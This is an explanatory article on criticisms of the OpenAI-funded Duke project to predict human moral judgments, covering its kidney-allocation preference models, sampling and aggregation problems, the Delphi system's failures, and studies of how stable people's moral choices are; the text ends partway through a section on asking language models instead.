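# Criticisms of the Duke and OpenAI project to predict human moral judgments with AI

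## The grant, the method and the first criticisms

Making Moral AI is a Duke University research project that set out to predict human moral judgments with software. A moral judgment is a person's view of what is right, wrong or ought to happen in a particular case, such as which of two patients should get a donated kidney. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, funded the project with a grant of $1 million, according to press reports. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a professor of practical ethics, led the work with Jana Schaich Borg, who studies social cognition. According to a Duke press release quoted by eWeek, the project aimed to develop algorithms that predict people's judgments in cases with "conflicts among morally relevant features" in medicine, law and business.

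Most criticism of this project by name appeared in short news items in late 2024. The more developed arguments are about similar systems or come from the Duke researchers themselves, who have been fairly frank about what could go wrong.

### What OpenAI paid for

The grant became widely known through the yearly tax return that OpenAI's nonprofit parent files with the US Internal Revenue Service. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, signed on 13 November 2024, lists $333,333 in cash to Duke University for "Research AI Morality". The technology news site TechCrunch reported the entry later that month, and other outlets followed, including The Economic Times, whose story Currier (2024) reposted in *OpenAI’s funding into AI morality research*. The story described the payment as part of a three-year, $1 million grant, which is consistent with a payment of one third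 of that amount.

Press reports said the grant would end in 2025, but Duke University's own entry for the award, *Making Moral AI*, runs from 1 July 2022 to 30 June 2026. An extension would explain the difference, though neither account mentions one. Duke also names the funder as OpenAI LP, the company's for-profit arm at the time, while the tax return belongs to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's next return lists 22 grants to American organizations for 2024, none of them to Duke. The two returns therefore account for a third of the reported million. The rest may have been paid in other years or by the for-profit arm.

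heise online's *Predicting moral decisions*, a German report on the TechCrunch story, stated that the money funds a professorship. That looks like a mistake. Duke classes the award as a research grant, and Sinnott-Armstrong already held his chair.

TechCrunch asked Sinnott-Armstrong about the research, and he replied that he could not discuss it. Two retellings altered his reply. heise online wrote that he is "not allowed" to talk about his work, which suggests that somebody forbade him, while ForkLog's *OpenAI Backs Research into AI Morality* says he declined to comment, which suggests a choice. Neither outlet gives a reason for his silence, so there is little basis for inferring that he was barred from speaking.

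This line of research predates OpenAI's funding. Future of Life Institute's *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence* records an earlier $200,000 grant to Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist then at Duke, for building moral factors such as rights, roles and past promises into AI systems. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence* records a $205,147 grant for 2018 to 2020 to a project that Schaich Borg directed and had proposed with Sinnott-Armstrong. Schaich Borg's slide presentation *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence* lists OpenAI, Templeton and two Duke programs among her funders, and Sinnott-Armstrong has disclosed that he owns a company, Patient Preference Predictors, Inc.

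### How the method works

The fullest public outline of the method is *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021), which appeared about six months before OpenAI's funding began. It is therefore evidence of what the team had in mind, but not of what the grant produced. The paper opens with a transplant surgeon who got a phone call at 3 a.m. A kidney donor had died in a car crash, and the surgeon had a few minutes to choose a recipient. He was groggy, had no time to read charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want an AI that could help him make that choice.

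The Duke researchers consider two existing ways to give a computer some morality and find both inadequate. In the first, a programmer puts in general principles and the machine deduces verdicts from them, but somebody has to choose the principles, and moral philosophers have never agreed on a set. In the second, a programmer gives a learning system thousands of moral problems in people's own words, and the system finds patterns that predict the verdicts. This takes a huge amount of data because the system starts with no information about which details matter, and even the choice between "a" and "the" could be relevant. It also produces no reasons that a patient who lost out would recognize as reasons. The Duke proposal still uses machine learning but specifies beforehand which facts the system considers.

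Those facts about a patient, such as years on the waiting list or life expectancy after the transplant, are called features. The team planned to ask members of the public, doctors and hospital administrators what should and should not influence who gets a kidney. Researchers then tidy the answers, merge duplicates, add features that ethicists have proposed and participants may have forgotten, and show the edited list to new participants for correction. This produces separate lists of relevant, irrelevant and controversial features. In early surveys, the vast majority of participants considered race, gender, religion and wealth irrelevant, and almost all considered urgency, waiting time and the chance of success relevant. Mental health, criminal record and number of dependents were controversial.

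Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that the editing "requires assumptions and can allow bias to creep in". Checking the list with new participants helps, but they react to a list the researchers have already worded.

The next step is preference elicitation, which means asking people to choose between options and inferring a model of what they value from their choices. The method doesn't ask people directly how much each feature matters because the authors think people are better at naming relevant features than at reporting how much weight those features should have in a conflict. Each question is a pairwise comparison that describes two kidney patients, with some features favoring one and some the other, and asks who should get the organ. Participants on the team's website could also choose to flip a coin, which helps to show which differences between patients they treat as too small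 to matter.

The number of possible questions grows quickly with the number of features. Three features can be split between two patients in three ways so that neither patient has the advantage on every feature. With ten features there are 511 ways, even without varying the size of each difference. No participant will answer that many questions, so the researchers can only ask the most informative ones.

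From the answers, the computer fits a model to each person. The 2021 paper does not commit itself to one kind. A common choice for data like these is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each feature a weight, adds up a score for each patient, and turns the difference between the two scores into a probability:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

In an invented example, one participant's answers imply a weight of 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.2 for each year of waiting. Patient A would gain 20 years and has waited one, for a score of 2.2. Patient B would gain 10 years and has waited four, for a score of 1.8. The model gives about a 60% chance that this participant picks A. Researchers fit the weights to some of a person's answers and test them on answers they held out.

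A model like this is attractive because anybody can read it. If age carries a heavy weight, age is probably among that person's reasons. But Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg doubt that moral considerations behave like weights on a scale, and they mock the idea of subtracting four kilograms of fault from five kilograms of dependents. They point out that having several children may count in a patient's favor, but count for much less if the patient has a conviction for child abuse. A plain sum of weights cannot represent that, so the modeler has to add terms for combinations of features. Each added term makes the model harder to read and increases the number of answers it needs. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hope that machine learning will capture more of these interactions than people can, but they do not expect it to capture them all.

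Aggregation can then combine many people's judgments or individual models into a group model. The paper says only briefly that there are several competing ways to do this and that "it is not clear which is best for these purposes". The gap does not matter much for the surgeon at 3 a.m., because he would consult a model trained on hundreds of his own past choices. It matters a great deal for the wider scheme, which the paper calls Artificial Improved Democracy, because that scheme bases its claim to be democratic on surveys of the general public.

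"Improved" refers to a further step, in which the team would correct the models for error. The target is an idealized judgment, the one a person would make by their own standards if they were free of ignorance, confusion and bias. To address ignorance, the researchers would give participants no information, some, a moderate amount or a lot, and measure how much their choices change. To address confusion, they would describe patients by three, six or nine features and check whether any feature gains weight only when the description includes more features. To address bias, they would withhold facts such as race from both participants and the model.

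The researchers recognize that withholding race or wealth is not enough, because a postal code can stand in for either. They would therefore also compare the chances of, for example, a black and a white patient who are otherwise alike, and adjust for any gap. That check requires someone to keep the data on race. The researchers acknowledge that they had not tested all of these corrections. They also note that the test for confusion is ambiguous, since a participant who weighs age differently when shown nine features may be confused or may have recognized that age matters differently in that context. If the experimenter mistakes the second case for the first, the correction will alter a considered judgment.

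The last step is to offer the prediction to whoever has to decide. If it matches the surgeon's judgment, he has grounds for more confidence. If it doesn't, he has a reason to stop and think, or to call the ethics committee if there is time. The paper states that "the doctor still has to decide". It also compares the system to satellite navigation. The press picked up the researchers' phrase "moral GPS", meaning an AI that suggests a moral course while the person still decides.

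The GPS comparison also counts against the paper. The paper says that drivers often do and should trust the GPS even when their instincts point elsewhere, which is much more deference than treating its directions as a reason to stop and think. Drivers also find out fairly soon when the directions were wrong, whereas nothing that happens after a surgeon gives the kidney to patient A will show whether patient B had the better claim. The paper mentions the fear that people who rely on a moral AI will lose the skill of judging for themselves and fail to notice its mistakes. It calls these dangers "overblown" and says that they can be minimized, but gives no evidence for either statement.

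### The objections in the press

TechCrunch's report made three brief, general points against the idea of predicting moral judgments with AI, and the writer mainly had current chatbots in mind. The report used Delphi, an earlier system that gave moral verdicts on situations typed in by users, as a cautionary example. The Duke paper discussed above came out three years before this coverage, so any answers it contains to these points were written before TechCrunch raised them.

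The first criticism was that AI models are statistical machines that learn patterns from examples and use them to make predictions, without any grasp of ethical concepts or of the reasoning and emotion that go into a moral decision. heise online similarly wrote that such systems derive probabilities from past human decisions, and eWeek called it "a long shot" for current technology to grasp the nuances of moral judgment.

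This description fits both a chatbot and a kidney model, which is only a set of fitted weights. Whether it counts as an objection depends on what the model is for. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg wrote that such a system need not endorse or even understand the judgments it predicts. If the surgeon only wants to know what he would say when rested, a statistical machine may be the right tool. The objection is stronger when someone treats the output as moral advice, which the GPS comparison encourages.

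TechCrunch's second point was that models trained on web text tend to repeat the values of the Western, educated, industrialized societies that produce most of it, and to miss the values of people who post little online. This objection applies to chatbots, but not to a model fitted to one surgeon's answers about kidney patients, because that model uses no web text.

A group model still depends on who took the survey, and the 2021 paper briefly acknowledges that a different sample might give different results. Neither the tax return nor Duke's entry for the award describes the kind of model that OpenAI's money supported. If the funded work used language models at any stage, the objection about web text would apply fully to that stage.

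The third criticism was that philosophers have argued over ethical theories for thousands of years without reaching general agreement, so there is no agreed standard to build into a machine. This is a serious objection to a system that deduces verdicts from principles, and the Duke researchers had already called the choice of principles the biggest problem for that approach. Their own method partly avoids the objection. It uses people's verdicts as data, whether those verdicts rest on consequences or duties, so a utilitarian and a Kantian can answer the same questions about the same patients.

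The models will not always give the same answers, and when a hospital wants one ranking for everybody, the disagreement returns as a dispute about how to combine them. AI News' *OpenAI funds $1 million study on AI and morality at Duke University* (2024) raised the related question of who determines the moral framework for such tools. For the kidney model, the framework is determined by the people who recruit the participants, edit the list of features and choose the rule for adding up the results.

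## Whose judgments the models learn from

One objection to a moral model is that the people whose answers go into it may not represent the patients and hospitals it will affect. Another is that even representative people may be prejudiced or mistaken. Better recruitment helps with the first problem but does nothing about prejudice, because if most of a population shares a prejudice, a more representative sample will only reproduce it more accurately.

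### Who answered the Duke surveys

In 2021 the Duke team planned to question doctors and hospital administrators as well as the general public. Three later studies used commercial survey panels, and none was designed to recruit doctors or kidney patients.

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States between January and July 2024, recruiting them through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants. The team wanted to hear from lay people, with or without experience of kidney disease, because other researchers had already studied the views of doctors and patients. Twenty interviews can show how differently people reason, which was the aim, but not what Americans in general think.

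Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) also recruited participants through Prolific for *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, which OpenAI helped to fund. They admitted only experienced survey-takers, with at least 50 earlier submissions and an approval rating of 98% or more. Participants had to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Only 17 of the 30 recruits in one study and 29 of the 82 in the other answered all 600 questions. The researchers kept everyone who had answered at least 300, which left 19 and 52 people. They say these samples are too small and too concentrated in the United States to generalize from. They add that their participants had no immediate stake in the decisions, and that doctors or kidney patients might have changed their answers more or less often.

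Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,410 people through the survey company Qualtrics for *Moral Change or Noise?*, which was also supported by OpenAI. Of these, 1,227 passed all the attention checks, but only 132 completed all five sessions. The analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three sessions, 29% of those who began.

Losing that many people matters if those who leave judge differently from those who stay. People willing to complete repeated 22-minute sessions about imaginary kidney patients may also answer more carefully. The published figures for age, race and gender (74% white, 61% female, 16% over 50) cover the overall pool, so they cannot be used to compare the people who stayed with those who left.

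The funding records do not specify what kind of model OpenAI paid for, but one of the three prediction methods in the Qualtrics study was a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The press objection about the values in web text therefore applies to at least that part of the funded work.

### Who should have a say

A sample can represent only a particular group, and the groups that could be sampled here disagree, so the choice of respondents partly determines the result. Keswani and colleagues summarize earlier research in which kidney specialists gave priority to medical factors and preferred to leave social ones to policymakers. Patients in Britain and Australia thought that both medical facts and personal ones such as age were relevant. Another study found that ethicists, health professionals and the general public favored significantly different policies for allocating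 organs.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue for asking the public. Expert committees often have different values from the community around them, and the public pays for public hospitals, which gives it some right to have its values represented. A hospital that ignores those values may also lose public support.

Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, noted that even a representative sample of the public would lack relevant knowledge about transplants. She suggested finding ways for experts to correct or moderate the results, and perhaps giving extra weight to doctors, policymakers and the patients and donors in the exchange. But a doctor's knowledge of survival rates does not settle how much a patient's children should count. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) made that point themselves in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align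 with Human Values* and admitted that the best mix of stakeholders was unclear.

Patients have the most at stake, which is a strong reason to ask them but also a reason to ask others, because a 68-year-old on the waiting list has a personal interest in whether age counts. A sensible division would leave the medical facts to doctors and the values to everyone affected, but it would not settle how many votes each group gets.

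The personal model for a surgeon at 3 a.m. avoids the sampling problem because it learns only from that surgeon's judgments. But its answers then depend on one person's values, so two similar patients with different surgeons could get different answers.

### The kidney-exchange algorithm

The kidney-exchange project is the group's clearest example of survey answers changing patients' chances of getting a transplant, although only in a simulation. It predates the OpenAI grant, and the researchers collected the data in 2016 and 2017. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors with one another. Software looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and Freedman and colleagues used people's moral judgments to break those ties.

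The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They asked 100 people to name four traits that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up most often, with 80 mentions in favor and 10 against. Health-related behavior, such as diet and drug use, had 53 in favor and 5 against, and general health had 44 and 9. Dependents came fourth, with 18 and 5. The researchers kept the top three.

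They then gave each trait two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people compared all 28 pairs of the eight possible patients, taking seven minutes on average, and were paid a dollar each. They chose the 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major health problem in 94% of the comparisons that included that patient. They chose the 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission in 6.4% of that patient's comparisons.

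A Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into a score for each kind of patient. The modeled probability of choosing one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores. The most popular patient scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the modeled chance that a respondent prefers the first is 81% (1 divided by 1.236). The least popular patient scored 0.003.

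The researchers ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching with the scores and 20 without them. About 62% of patients overall got a match in both sets. Every kind of patient had roughly that chance without the scores, but with them the most popular kind got a match nearly twice as often as the least popular.

Almost all of the change fell on pairs that were already hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. A 70-year-old drinker with type O lost much more than one whose blood type was easier to match. The researchers also tried scores that kept the same order but were nearly equal, from 1 down to 0.993, and the results barely changed. The results depended almost entirely on the ranking, so a slight preference among survey respondents could reduce a patient's chance of a match about as much as an overwhelming one.

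Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using these weights in a real exchange. They said their participants might not represent the population, and that a real system would need input from patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff. They also said that whoever sets the priorities should have access to expert advice, for example on the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission.

The researchers' questions already contained many moral assumptions, which a more representative sample would not have removed. The instructions in the first survey gave age as an example of a trait to consider, which the researchers admit probably increased the number of people who named it. They also admit that many more people might have endorsed considering criminal record if the survey had asked about it directly. The cutoff after three traits excluded dependents from the model. Drinking alcohol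 represented all health-related behavior, so respondents could not show whether they would judge a bad diet less harshly.

The second survey also made respondents choose between two patients who differed only in how much they drank, even if they thought drinking should not count. The model could therefore record a preference about drinking but not an objection to considering it. The coin-flip option on the team's later website partly fixes this. The researchers also decided that the number of transplants always comes first, whoever the patients are. This is a reasonable moral rule, and they had no survey data on trading one patient for two, but respondents did not vote on it.

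### Delphi and the prejudices of the crowd

Delphi is the standard example of what can go wrong when a system learns morality from a crowd. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put it online in October 2021, and its developers described it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Delphi was a neural network trained on human judgments, and it gave short verdicts such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay".

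The training data combined five existing collections. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) traced the situations partly or wholly to the discussion site Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The judgments came from Mechanical Turk workers, who were overwhelmingly white and American in the collections that recorded their demographics.

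Some of Delphi's answers changed sensibly with context. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of ignoring a phone call from one's boss, which Delphi rated as bad, even on a workday, but as justifiable during a meeting. The 90% in that headline measures agreement with human judgments, so a prejudice that Delphi shares with its human judges counts as a success.

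Other answers changed with the wording for no good reason. Nautilus reported that "becoming a robot" was rated bad but "becoming a cyborg" was rated acceptable. The philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan gave more examples in an essay for the Carnegie Council, an ethics organization. Spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was rated okay, but spending $15 billion was rated wasteful. Mashing potatoes violently to feed one's children was rated immoral, presumably because the workers had objected to violence in other contexts. Visitors also found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts.

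The institute added a disclaimer within days, and soon required users to accept terms and conditions. An updated version no longer gave some of the worst answers. The developers admitted mistakes in a blog post and said they were surprised at how hard people had tried to expose the system's limits. Allen and Karlan thought the developers should have expected this, because Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day over racist and sexist posts. They also accused the developers of dismissing ethical theory as "arbitrary and simplistic" while ignoring two decades of research on machine morality.

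Talat and colleagues argued that the whole approach confuses the average opinion with the right one. This concerned them more than the silly answers, which a later version might fix. If many people guess the weight of an ox, the average can come very close because the ox has a weight that anyone can check, but moral questions have no such check. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudiced views about Roma, and a model trained on a representative sample of those people could reproduce the prejudice. A model trained on majority opinion in earlier centuries would have learned justifications of slavery.

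Talat and colleagues also rejected the developers' description of Delphi as a model of "descriptive ethics", one that reports what people think. A survey can show that 70% of respondents disapprove of an act, but Delphi gave verdicts such as "it's wrong" about situations that nobody in its data had judged. They called the result "populism without democracy". People change their moral views by arguing with each other, and a user cannot argue with a verdict that no particular person holds or answers for.

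The developers published a later account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence. It starts from the fact that millions of people already rely on chatbots and similar systems when they make decisions. Its authors include the philosopher Regina Rini, which partly answers the complaint that computer scientists had written the original paper almost alone. People's existing reliance on AI systems is a good reason to study the moral content of AI output, but a weaker reason to train a system on crowdworkers' verdicts. If users already treat such output as advice, that also supports the critics' point that a description can easily become a prescription.

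The Duke method avoids several of Delphi's failures. A kidney model does not read free text, so an adverb like "violently" cannot reverse its prediction. It covers one kind of decision and uses only the traits on its list. Race is not on the list, so no respondent can vote against a patient for being Roma. The team can also model each person separately instead of averaging everyone's judgments. Allen and Karlan's complaint about neglected scholarship does not apply, since Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg organize their discussion around a book that Allen co-wrote.

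The difference would shrink if Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg extended their method to law, the military, business and personal life, as they want to. Each new area would need its own list of traits, and it is hard to see where a list for personal life would end. The objection about majority prejudice also still applies to their method. Their existing list includes drinking, and a majority can be wrong about drinkers as well as about Roma.

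### The Duke reply

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had published an answer to the problem of prejudice before Talat and colleagues criticized Delphi. They agree that the public is sometimes wrong, and they propose to predict idealized judgments, free of ignorance, confusion and bias, instead of actual ones.

This approach draws on an argument by Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice in the 1970s. Marshall wrote that most Americans lacked the information to judge the death penalty, and that they would find it shocking, unjust and unacceptable if they were better informed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study as confirming this. They conclude that researchers can use statistics to estimate what people would believe under better conditions, and that public policy could follow those idealized judgments, though they expect this to be controversial.

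They also draw on a philosophical tradition of judging acts by the reactions of an ideal observer who is informed, rational and impartial. Some philosophers in this tradition hold that the observer's disapproval is what makes an act wrong. In the Duke version, the disapproval is only evidence that the act is wrong, and an ideal observer could still be mistaken.

One worry is that "idealized" judgments are just judgments corrected to agree with the researchers. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that the aim is to help participants "apply their own standards". Nearly everyone criticizes other people's moral judgments as ignorant, confused or biased, and so already accepts that these are defects. A doctor who believes that race should not affect who gets a kidney, but who favors white patients without noticing, would presumably welcome the correction.

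This answer works well for that doctor, but less well when people disagree about what counts as a bias. The paper calls a judgment biased if it results from a cognitive bias or from a trait that "should not affect" it, so somebody has to decide which traits those are. The researchers used surveys to decide. That works for race, which the vast majority of participants wanted to exclude, but not for a criminal record, which divided them. In the Duke interviews, some people wanted a patient's serious crimes to count against them, while others feared that this would make existing systemic biases worse. The method cannot correct a judgment influenced by a criminal record until somebody decides whether the record should count.

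More information may not settle such disputes, and the researchers would have to choose which information to give. A cancer's survival rate is fairly neutral, but telling participants that alcohol dependence is a disease just before they compare a drinker with a non-drinker is closer to taking a side in the dispute.

A prejudice can also survive the correction. Suppose a participant knows the facts, is not confused, and still thinks Roma patients should wait longer than others. By his own standards there is nothing to correct. The model will learn his prejudice unless the researchers remove it. If they remove it because an ideal observer must be impartial, they impose a standard that he rejects, which they said they would not do. The paper mentions in passing that the team "could exclude these features on other grounds as well". That is probably the right policy, but the protection against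 a prejudiced majority then comes from the researchers' own moral judgment rather than the participants' standards.

Prejudice can also enter through traits that most people accept as relevant. If police and courts treat black people more harshly, black patients will have more convictions on their records, and a model that penalizes convictions will give them fewer kidneys. The team's proposed check for racial bias will not detect this, because it compares only patients with the same record.

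A committee currently sets the weights in the US exchange, in a way that Freedman and colleagues describe as ad hoc and often opaque. With a fitted model, a patient can at least see which traits counted and by how much. But a hospital that adopted one would still need people with the authority to decide whether to include a criminal record among those traits, and to explain that decision to the patients it affects.

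## Disagreement and changes of mind in a fitted model

Even with the right participants and features, the Duke researchers have to turn people's answers into weights. This is difficult because people disagree with each other and many answer differently when asked the same question a few days later.

Boerstler and colleagues write the Bradley–Terry model in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing patient A divided by the chance of choosing patient B:

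ln(P(A) / P(B)) = w₁ × (A₁ − B₁) + w₂ × (A₂ − B₂) + …

Here w₁ is the weight a person gives to the first feature, and A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values for it. Each feature affects the prediction only through the difference between the patients' values, so waiting time has no effect if both have waited five years.

### Averaging people who disagree

In an invented example, patient A would gain five more years of life than patient B, but B has waited two years longer. Ruth's answers imply a weight of 0.2 for each year of life and 0.1 for each year of waiting. Her log-odds are 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, which gives a 69% chance that she picks A. Omar cares more about waiting. His weights are 0.05 and 0.6, so his log-odds are −0.95 and he has a 28% chance of picking A.

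The simplest way to combine them is to average their weights, which gives 0.125 for life and 0.35 for waiting. The log-odds are then −0.075 and the chance of picking A is 48%.

The 48% result is close to a coin flip and matches neither person's view. Two people who were both torn between the patients would produce the same figure, so it can't be used to tell indecision from disagreement. A hospital should probably treat the two situations differently. Flipping a coin may be fair if everyone is torn, but if people disagree about whether waiting matters more than benefit, they have reason to debate that before flipping one.

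Averaging raw weights also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because the model fits larger weights to them. If Omar had the same priorities but applied them more consistently, his weights might be 0.2 and 2.4, and the averaged chance of picking A would fall to 18%. Researchers can prevent this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size.

Rescaling does not protect minorities, however. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied systems that average the differing weights of a majority and a minority. They criticized a proposal for driverless cars by Noothigattu and colleagues, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which used about 18 million answers from 1.3 million people. Heidari is also a co-author of the three Duke studies discussed below, so the Duke team knows the criticism well.

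Feffer and colleagues treat each group's weights as an arrow whose direction shows what the group cares about most. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that everyone in a group has the same arrow. The averaged arrow lies between the majority's and the minority's, but closer to the majority's than the sizes of the groups would suggest. If the minority is 30% of the population and the arrows are at right angles, the averaged weights give the minority's answer in about 26% of the cases on which the groups disagree. If the arrows are 150 degrees apart, that falls to about 13%. At wide angles, the minority's weights mostly cancel part of the majority's and do little to change the direction of the average. Recruiting more people would not help, since the result depends on each group's share of the population.

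The problem gets worse if people answer strategically. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always bring the average back to what it really wants by exaggerating its weights. When there is a stable outcome, the majority wins every disputed case, but sometimes there is none because one group can always gain by changing its answers again. Paid survey-takers judging imaginary patients have little reason to answer strategically, but a patients' association or a transplant center would have more.

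A system could instead pick a participant at random for each decision and follow that person's model. A 30% minority would then decide 30% of disputed cases, and nobody would gain by misreporting their judgments. But the draw could give two similar patients different answers, which would be hard to defend to the patient who lost.

These percentages do not apply directly to the earlier kidney-exchange algorithm, which pooled everyone's choices instead of averaging personal weights. But little except the ranking mattered in that algorithm, and the ranking could also fail to reflect a minority's priorities.

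### The same person on another day

A personal model avoids the averaging problem, but it assumes that the person has a settled view. Boerstler and colleagues tested this assumption by repeating six pairs of patients in every session of their two surveys, shuffling the order of the patients and features to make the repeats harder to recognize. They were left with 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two.

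Their measure is response stability, the share of times a person gives their own most common answer to a repeated question. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%.

Stability was about 99% in both studies on the easy pairs, where nearly all participants agreed, and 86% to 88% on Study Two's three contested pairs. In one contested pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, was obese and could expect to work more hours after the transplant. Participants chose A 53% of the time. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six repeated pairs.

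Answers to Study One's contested pairs were more stable, ranging from 90% to 95%, but only one of those pairs divided people as much as the researchers had intended.

In Study Two, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and they changed their answers more often when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. They were hesitating over close calls, so carelessness does not seem to be the main explanation for their inconsistency. This is awkward for the method because close calls are also the most informative questions. Everyone would give a kidney to a patient who has the stronger case on every feature, so that answer gives almost no information about anyone's weights.

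Instability also limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose a man picks A in 86 out of 100 presentations of the same pair. A model that uses only the patients' features, without randomness, makes the same prediction every time. It will be right 86 times if it predicts A and 14 times if it predicts B, so its accuracy on this pair cannot exceed 86%. A model that picked A at random 86% of the time would do worse, matching him only about 76% of the time.

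The models in this study averaged 91% accuracy in Study One and 89% in Study Two. These results are compatible with the limit because most of the 60 pairs in a session were random combinations, and many were presumably easy. Some of the 9% to 11% of choices that the models got wrong were probably impossible to predict.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, compared with about 74% for models of two different people. The researchers were surprised that the difference was so small.

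The comparison probably understates how much more people differ from each other than from themselves over time. The models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of one person used a single session each, which leaves much more room for error. When the researchers generated answers from a rule that never changed, models fitted to separate sessions still agreed only about 88% of the time. It is fairer to compare the 80% agreement between models of the same person with that figure. The gap suggests that people do change how they decide, but less than the comparison with strangers implies.

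The larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, appeared in November 2025. Keswani and colleagues analyzed 404 people, who saw six pairs of patients twice in every session. Each patient had eight features, and the researchers measured stability in the same way.

On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven features favored one patient and only one favored the other.

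The researchers then divided participants by how stable their answers were and by how much their fitted models changed between sessions. They compared the 153 people who were unstable on both measures with the 147 who were stable on both. A Bradley–Terry model with a small neural network for scoring had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was only 5 points for a fine-tuned GPT-2, but GPT-2 made more errors than the other methods in every group. It was trained on everyone's answers together and could not adapt well to one person.

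Some of the extra error follows from the limit on accuracy described above. But in three of the four tests, the Bradley–Terry model's predictions for the least stable group also got worse as more questions passed since training. This suggests that these people were changing how they decided, since pure noise would make the model equally inaccurate throughout.

Keswani and colleagues argue that instability is more than random noise because it is associated with difficult choices, longer deliberation and the use of many features. The worsening predictions are better evidence for this than the link with difficulty, which is weak evidence because a Bradley–Terry model predicts more switching on close calls even if the weights never change. For example, Ruth's fixed weights give her a 69% chance of picking A, so the model, taken literally, predicts that she will pick B about three times in ten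 without any change in her values.

### Rules that a weighted sum misses

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people, and the interviews help explain what the surveys cannot. Participants talked through three pairs of patients and gave their reasons as they went. Most later said that assigning weights to features described their thinking well, although they could not say what the weights were. The Bradley–Terry model is therefore a reasonable place to start, but much of what participants did was not adding up weighted features.

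Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before considering it. One participant cared whether a patient had any children at all, and did not want to weigh the suffering of one bereaved child against that of two. A weighted sum that adds the same amount for each child misrepresents this view. It makes the advantage of three children over one twice the advantage of one child over none, although this participant would give a lot of weight to having any children and none to having more than one.

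Some people used one feature to decide how much another should matter. Two said that dependents counted only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough to make that likely. One gave waiting time more weight in the third pair of patients than in the second because the patients in the third pair were otherwise more alike.

Replacing the number of children with a yes-or-no feature would fix the first of these problems. But someone would have to know the rule beforehand, and different people follow different rules.

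Four of the 20 people changed an opinion during the conversation. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not matter, but then counted them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their minds. A survey would record only each person's final choice, so it would miss these doubts and changes of mind.

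Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, while 17 urged caution, and many wanted a human to make the final decision. One worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process". Another liked the idea of letting a computer do the "cold math" to avoid feeling guilty afterwards, a motive that should worry the designers of such a system.

A later paper, *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025), responds to the objection that a weighted sum is the wrong form for the model. Its models use the kinds of rules that the interviewees had described, and were tested on data from 15 participants in Boerstler's first study and 40 in the second. The paper reports that they were highly accurate and gave more insight into how people decide than ordinary logistic models or decision trees. This approach does not solve the problem of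 people changing their rules from one week to the next.

### Asking a chatbot instead

Asking a large language model who should get a kidney would avoid the trouble of surveys. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach. Penn State University led the study, which was presented at the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in June 2026. The study reuses data from the Duke group's experiments but does not criticize the Duke project. John Dickerson had worked on the kidney-exchange algorithm.

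The first test used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. Of the human answers, 17.3% went against the majority's choice. When the researchers put the same questions to each language model 60 times, the equivalent figure ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. The models usually agreed with people about age and drinking taken separately, but less reliably about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favor patients with fewer dependents.

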